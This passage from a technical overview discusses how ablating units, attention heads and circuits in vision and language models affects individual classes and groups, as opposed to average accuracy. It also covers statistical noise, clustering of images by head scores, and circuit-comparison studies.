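Zhou and colleagues use "class accuracy drop" for the fall in one class's accuracy when a unit is removed. Each unit has 365 such drops, one per class, and the largest is its max class accuracy drop. In the last convolutional layer, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by at most 1 point, but for more than half of the units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

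This helped to settle a disagreement about specialised units. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* had found that units responding mainly to one class matter little for overall accuracy, and had warned that studying them could be misleading. Both studies measured a unit's specialisation by its class selectivity,

(m₁ − m₀) / (m₁ + m₀),

where m₁ is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and m₀ its average on all the others. A value of 0 means that the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 that it responds to only one. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the more selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy when removed. But they did more damage to the class that suffered most. Ranking units by overall accuracy therefore makes specialists look dispensable.

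Selectivity gave some indication of which class would suffer most. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for every class picked the worst-hit class 38% of the time on networks it hadn't been trained on.

To check that this was a property of the units, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions by rotating a layer's representation at random, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating it back. This reduced accuracy on any single class less than removing a real unit did. The specialisation also depended on training. When they trained the network with dropout in the last convolutional layer, removing a unit there caused a much smaller maximum drop in class accuracy.

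### The same test on attention heads

Nobody appears to have published the full test for a vision transformer, which would score every head on every class. The result could well be less dramatic than for convolutional units, because a single head can hold information about many classes. A head of ViT-Base outputs 64 numbers per token, while a convolutional unit outputs one per position.

*Chop Chop BERT* (2021) comes close to measuring head importance by class, using VisualBERT, a model that answers questions about images. It removes one head at a time and reports the relative change in accuracy for each category of question, such as colours, counting or sports. For most categories, removing a head does little harm, and it sometimes helps. Comparing categories is risky because a fall from 20% to 18% counts as much as one from 80% to 72%. The categories also group questions rather than objects,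 and a head that matters for counting may not matter for any particular object.

The closest result for an image encoder comes from *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. The model sorts 25,416 photographs of people into 42 occupations. The study selects four heads in the last three layers whose outputs align with words about gender, and applies mean ablation to their direct contributions to the final representation. (Later parts of the network don't get to react, so the scores miss any indirect effects.)

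Ablation barely changed overall accuracy, which rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. Ablating random heads from the same layers gave an average of 64.16%. But accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors and fell by 5.4 points for nurses. The unmodified model had labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, and ablation made it less likely to predict "nurse" for women in general.

Most of the effect on doctors came from head 4 of layer 23, the last layer. Ablating only this head changed the share of correct answers as follows:

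| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 37.2% to 38.3% | 13.4% to 26.3% |
| Craftsmen | 41.5% to 38.6% | 31.6% to 39.2% |

The second row shows that a class can hide opposite effects, just as a dataset can. The craftsmen were 598 men and 158 women, so the percentages correspond to 17 fewer correct answers for men and 12 more for women. Accuracy over all 756 photographs fell by only 0.7 points, so someone who looked at class accuracy alone would conclude that the head hardly matters for craftsmen.

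These four heads can't show how specialised heads usually are, because the study picked them for their connection with gender. It also tuned the selection thresholds on the same photographs and required that accuracy not fall, so the small gain in overall accuracy is weak evidence.

### The group the model handles worst

When some groups matter more than their size suggests, one can report the accuracy of the worst group instead of the average. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. A model that relies on the background can have high average accuracy and still fail on water birds shown on land backgrounds.

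*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* reports worst-group and average accuracy for a CLIP model used without any training on the task. Removing the "interfering" heads raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points and average accuracy from 76.6% to 83.3%. Removing random heads instead gave an average accuracy of 76.2%. Over the five random trials, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for the worst group and 1.3 for the average, so both gains are much larger than the variation between random removals.

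The worst group gained about twice as much as the average, and Maliha and Hougen's results on the same dataset show an even larger difference. A global ranking by average accuracy would probably have shown that some of these heads are harmful, but it would have understated their harm to the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, so it doesn't change when removing a head lowers accuracy on a group that was doing well, as long as that group stays above the lowest. The worst group may also be a different group after the removal.

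### Small groups are noisy

Li and colleagues had 1,000 images, but only 50 per class. With a standard deviation of 0.10 across images, the standard error of a head's mean score is 0.003 over the whole dataset and 0.014 over one class. A difference of 0.01 between two heads can therefore be convincing over the whole dataset but is too small to distinguish from noise within one class, unless the two heads' scores rise and fall together from image to image.

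There are also many more comparisons, since 144 heads and 20 classes give 2,880 class means. If no head's effect depended on the class, testing each mean against the head's overall mean at the usual 5% level would still produce about 144 false positives.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a common remedy. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted results are false. *Locating Demographic Bias* uses it to decide which of the 42 occupations show a gender difference, and finds 19. The paper also requires at least 20 images of each gender in an occupation. This excludes the 55 people labelled non-binary, since no occupation has more than 10 of them.

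Even a minimum of 20 images is low. In the study's results for age, ablating head 4 of layer 23 lowered accuracy on older guards from 44.8% to 41.4%, a difference of one photograph out of 29.

The max class accuracy drop is especially sensitive to noise because it is the largest of many noisy numbers. Suppose removing a head changes whether the answer is right on a random 5% of images, with as many gains as losses. With 50 images per class, the change in a class's accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The largest drop among ImageNet's 1,000 classes will then typically be around 10 points, even though the head is not specific to any class. One solution is to find the worst-hit class on half of the images and measure its drop on the other half.

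Another option is to pull each class mean towards the head's overall mean, by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. The class's deviation from the overall mean is multiplied by

τ² / (τ² + s²/n),

where s is the standard deviation within the class, n the number of images and τ the standard deviation of the true class means. If s is 0.10, n is 50 and τ is 0.02, the factor is 2/3, so a class that appears to be 0.06 above the overall mean gets an estimate of 0.04 above it. With 1,000 images per class the factor would be 0.98, and the correction would hardly matter.

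### Grouping images by their scores

Class labels may not be the right way to divide the images. The head that attends to the fence in the overskirt photograph may do no harm on overskirts photographed indoors but the same harm on other classes photographed in front of fences.

One can instead group images by their scores, whatever their labels. Each image's row in the score matrix is a vector of 144 numbers, and images with similar rows belong together. The image map of Li and colleagues uses t-SNE to place such images near each other, but the user has to spot the clusters, and an image's position mostly reflects how well the model predicts it.

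A clustering algorithm assigns every image to a group. The best-known, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each row to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In the ten-image example with heads A, B and C, the best division into two clusters puts images 1 to 5 in one and images 6 to 10 in the other, because C's effect changes sign between them.

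Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, developed a version that compares rankings of a model's input features. They take the absolute value of each score, then scale each row to sum to one. They measure how much the order of the features differs between two rows, giving more weight to differences involving important features. They then cluster the rows with k-medoids, a relative of k-means in which the centre of each cluster is an actual row. For heads, each cluster's centre would correspond to a real photograph that one could look at.

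In a test of the method on 2,000 artificial cases, about half depended only on feature A and the rest only on feature B. A single global score would have rated the two features about equal, which is wrong for every case. The method returned two clusters. The first had 953 cases, and its central row gave A 93% of the importance. The second had 1,047 cases, and its central row gave B 95%.

Taking absolute values is a poor choice for heads, though. It makes images 2 to 10 of the ten-image example identical, because C's effect is the same size on all of them. With two clusters, image 1 is then in one and the other nine images are in the other, which hides C's change of sign. Dividing by the total also gives an image on which no head matters much the same weight as one on which a single head determines the answer. Tiny differences between near-zero scores can then determine which cluster the first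 kind of image joins.

An algorithm like k-means will divide any set of images into k groups, even if the rows form one continuous cloud. Ibrahim and colleagues choose k with the silhouette score. For each row, let a be its average distance to the other rows in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. It is close to 1 for a row in a well-separated cluster and close to 0 for a row on the border between two clusters. If the average score is low for every k, there are probably no distinct groups.

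### Whether different rankings mean different mechanisms

If two groups of images have different important heads, the model may still process them in the same way. The best evidence on this concerns circuits, small sets of connections between heads and MLPs that can reproduce a model's behaviour on some task when everything else is ablated.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, examined what averaging does to them. The usual methods score every connection on every example, average over the dataset and keep the connections with the highest averages. Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in equal parts, simple addition and remembering which object is in which box, and kept the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each circuit by the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that it preserved:

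| Circuit found on | Addition | Objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits fail on each other's tasks, so the model seems to solve the two tasks differently. Yet the mixed dataset gives a single circuit that works for both. Only 28% of its connections appear in both of the other circuits, but its scores don't show that it is a combination. A global ranking of heads could similarly combine heads that never matter on the same image.

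This can also happen within a task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of names in a sentence, and compared 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits transferred, and in 7 pairs neither did. The totals mostly reflect one task, since 101 of the pairs involve objects in boxes. Both circuits transferred in all nine pairs that involved completing a repeated sequence.

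They also clustered the examples by their connection scores, as one might cluster images by their head scores. When a dataset mixed different tasks, each cluster contained examples from only one task. Clustering also mostly separated the variants in the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred. In the other 129 pairs, where the differences were subtler, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of the same examples.

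Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for more caution in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They asked five language models to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. They extracted three circuits for each model and word set, 75 in total. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, which looks like specialisation.

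But the connections found for only one band were useful for all of them. When the researchers added a band's own connections to the core shared by all the circuits, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as it did on that band. The differences in structure came largely from the search, which has to choose between connections that can replace each other. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.385, hardly more than the 0.366 for circuits from different bands.

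The tests can detect real differences. When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the same analysis correctly found separate mechanisms. But it could miss an advantage of one or two percentage points, and it didn't test for differences between positions in the text. A difference in word frequency is also much milder than the changes Rai and colleagues made, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

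*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) extracted a circuit for each ImageNet class from vision transformers. It compared up to 128 photographs of the class with copies in which an image editor had replaced the object with plausible background, and discarded connections that made little difference to the class's score. Related classes had more similar circuits. For example, the Pembroke corgi circuit shared many more connections with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit.

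Repeating the search for the same class produced circuits with Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, which means that circuits of equal size shared 75% to 89% of their connections. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the model. Comparisons between classes have to allow for this variation, because two classes with a similarity of 0.6 might differ no more than two runs on one class. The method also leaves out connections that carry only background information, since the background is the same in both versions of a photograph, so it would tend to miss a head that attends to a fence in the background.

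Leave-one-out scores avoid part of this problem because they involve no search and are the same every time, but redundancy between heads still affects them. In the earlier example of heads J, K and L, clustering the ten rows would separate image 10 from the rest, although only K, J's backup, behaves differently on that image.

Removing image 10's important heads from the other nine images wouldn't expose the mistake, because K would again make up for J. Restoring heads would expose it, because if J and K are both removed and only J is restored, the probability of the true class returns to 0.80 on all ten images. With real clusters, one can keep only the top heads of one cluster, ablate the rest and measure how well the model does on the images of another. Both studies of language models test their circuits by keeping the circuit and ablating the rest. However, keeping only, say, 20 of 144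 heads takes the model far from its normal state, so poor performance on the second cluster could simply mean that too little of the network is left.
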